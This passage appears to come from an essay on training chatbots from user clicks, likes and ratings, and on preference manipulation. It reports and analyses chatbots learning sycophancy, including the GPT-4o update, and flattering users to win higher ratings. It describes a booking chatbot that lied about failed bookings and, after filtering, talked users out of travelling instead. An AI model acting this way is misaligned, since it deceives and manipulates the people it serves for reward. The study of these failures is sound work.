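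Random guessing would be right half the time. A small open model was right 53.7 percent of the time before the researchers trained it on clicks from earlier tests, and 86.5 percent afterward. Anthropic's much stronger Opus 5.5 scored 72.1 percent without that training. Even a model one thirteenth the size of the first scored 83.2 percent after training on clicks.

The untrained small model favored headlines with question marks, although readers clicked on those less. In one pair, 1.20 percent of readers clicked on a headline in which a woman says that a superhero has a mental illness, and 0.27 percent clicked on one that asked why nobody was calling Batman crazy. Both Opus and the untrained small model picked the question.

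How much training on behavior helped depended on what the researchers wanted to predict. A trained model given frames from 200 new short videos predicted likes correctly 78 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for a model that was asked for predictions without this training. The two predicted clicks on news about equally well once both were given the reader's past clicks. No model predicted watch time much better than chance, which fits the earlier evidence that watch time depends heavily on the viewer's circumstances.

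Jung and An describe the untrained models' answers as reflecting stated preferences, but they didn't ask any readers what they preferred. They measured the gap between those answers and people's clicks, not between what people say and what they do.

The Upworthy tests also show that clicks don't measure whether readers benefit. Both headlines led to the same article, so the winning headline can't have given readers anything better once they clicked. It attracted more readers, but they benefited only if they were glad to have read the article. A developer can use a model trained on clicks to predict how people will react, but needs other evidence to decide which reactions to encourage.

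### When the system changes what people want

The Bradley-Terry formula gives each response a fixed score, but talking to a chatbot every day may change what a person likes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when a system can influence the preferences it is supposed to satisfy.

In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob each day. The first day is worth −100 to him, but it turns him into a believer, and each later day is worth 100. If showing him nothing is worth 0, three days of conspiracy theories total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 by the preferences he has each day, but −300 by his original preferences. A system that maximizes his satisfaction by the preferences he has each day will convert him if it plans at least three days ahead.

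A system can also gain by influencing people who would always prefer that it didn't. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot for comments on two pages of her novel, and it can respond to each page with candor or flattery. She starts out sober. Flattery leaves her charmed, and candor makes her sober again. When sober, she values candor at 2 and flattery at 1. When charmed, she is more generous and values candor at 5 and flattery at 3. She prefers candor in both moods, but the best policy depends on which mood the developer uses to judge the responses:

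| First response, second response | Judged by her mood at the start | Judged by her mood at each moment | Judged by her mood at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candor, candor | **4** | 4 | 4 |
| Flattery, candor | 3 | **6** | 3 |
| Candor, flattery | 3 | 3 | **8** |
| Flattery, flattery | 2 | 4 | 6 |

If the developer adds up the user's reactions as they occur, the best policy is to flatter her first so that she welcomes the candor that follows. The best policy is to end with flattery if the developer instead asks her to rate the whole conversation afterward. Candor throughout is best only if the developer judges the conversation as the user would in her initial mood.

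Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning resemble the policy of adding up reactions as they occur, because they total each moment's engagement. Standard training from human feedback is closer to judging at the end, since people compare responses after reading them. A chatbot trained this way can be rewarded for winning people over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving things out.

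Judging everything by a person's initial preferences avoids the problem with the novelist but creates another. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns the preferences of a client who endorses his own unhealthy ways of thinking. The chatbot would keep encouraging those ways of thinking, even if the client would otherwise have come to question them.

They compare eight standards, and each either leads to undesirable influence in some cases or is too cautious to be much use. The most cautious standard lets a system act only if every version of the person it could bring about would be at least as satisfied as if the system did nothing. Like P*, this standard does not rank options when the person's own judgments conflict. In Bob's case, the system must do nothing.

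Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that every interface shapes what people come to want, so developers should try to govern that influence instead of pretending to avoid it. In their view, a change in someone's preferences should rest on good evidence, not result from manipulation, and be one the person endorses on reflection. Bob might endorse his conversion, but it would fail the test of evidence. These tests help less when someone has gradually come to prefer short clips to long articles, since she may hold no false belief and may like her new tastes.

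### Better evidence or a better target?

A developer could train only on choices that people make under good conditions, which amounts to selecting a welfare-relevant domain. This is straightforward for a booking. If a user gives a thumbs-up because the chatbot falsely told her that she had a ticket, she has misunderstood what she got, so the rating fails Bernheim's test. The developer could drop the rating and ask her again after the trip. It is harder for advice about a quarrel, because she may never learn what would have happened if she had apologized.

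Williams and colleagues tried something similar by using another model to remove conversations with harmful responses from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk users out of traveling, for instance by mentioning the weather. The filter could remove only the harmful conversations it recognized, so training reinforced the ones it missed.

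Measuring outcomes over longer periods can also reveal harms that ratings of single responses would miss. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists who used AI, which found that early productivity gains came with a gradual loss of expertise. A specialist could reasonably rate every response as helpful while losing skills. Similarly, sycophantic responses can feel supportive while making people less willing to repair a relationship after a conflict.

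OpenAI moved in this direction after withdrawing its update. Its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. But measuring engagement over a longer period doesn't make it a measure of welfare. Denton and colleagues warn that when recommender platforms adopted long-term goals, they mostly measured them by retention, which can reward dependence. They also acknowledge that following people for months is expensive and that it is hard to separate the chatbot's effects from those of other parts of their lives.

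In Carroll and colleagues' model, planning further ahead can increase or decrease a system's incentive to influence users. Converting Bob takes three days to produce a benefit, so a system that planned only two days ahead would gain nothing from it. Clickbait gets a click now but loses the reader's trust, so only a system with a short horizon would choose it.

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that the problem is representing what people care about as a ranking. If someone puts her career before her friends, the ranking is the same whether she is ambitious or under pressure from her family. They propose "thick" models of value, which would also record why something matters to a person and how it relates to other things she values. In one of their examples, an assistant learns that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy, not the longest possible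 life. Such a model could distinguish a reader who opens famine reports out of interest from one who opens them out of duty. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical and has few working examples.

Tan Zhi-Xuan and other colleagues have also proposed that AI systems follow norms for the role they play, instead of users' preferences. A good editor tells a novelist that a chapter is dull, even if the novelist would rate praise more highly. A chatbot acting as an editor could follow the same norm without anyone working out what the novelist truly prefers. But many people use one chatbot as both an editor and a friend, and those roles have different duties.

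Norms also have to affect training and testing. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update. The update was sycophantic anyway, because the training rewards favored sycophancy and no test checked for it before release.

### How much discretion should developers have?

All of these proposals allow a developer to discount what users do. If users like something the developer would rather not provide, the developer can say that they chose under bad conditions, that they will regret it next year, that the wish isn't a real value, or that granting it would violate the chatbot's role. Edelman and colleagues raise this objection to the first proposal, because excluding choices requires judgments about what is good for people. Their own approach also needs such judgments, because someone has to decide what counts as a value and what is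 only a craving or a fad.

Outsiders can check claims about users' behavior. If a company says that a new version of its chatbot gets more hearts, anyone with the data can count them. A claim that the new version better serves users' vitality and joy is much harder to check. That is a good reason to keep collecting behavioral data, even if developers stop training chatbots to maximize the behavior it records.

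A developer who relies on users' behavior still has considerable discretion. Meta chose to reward hearts rather than another reaction, and raising their weight from 0.1 to 0.3 made the chatbot less helpful and more likely to say goodbye. Meta also chose to ask annotators which response was more engaging, when it could have asked which was more honest. Users made none of these decisions. A company that relies on user feedback can make them without defending them as judgments about what is good for people, whereas a company that discounts feedback at least has to give a reason.

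Developers could limit their discretion by stating which choices they discount and why, as Bernheim asks of economists, and by letting users overrule those decisions. OpenAI promised users more control over ChatGPT's behavior after the GPT-4o episode. The novelist could then ask for candor before she submits her pages, and decide for herself whether to turn it off after a harsh review. Personalization carries a risk, because a chatbot with more information about its users can better predict which of them will reward flattery. OpenAI has seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, though it has no evidence that this happens broadly.
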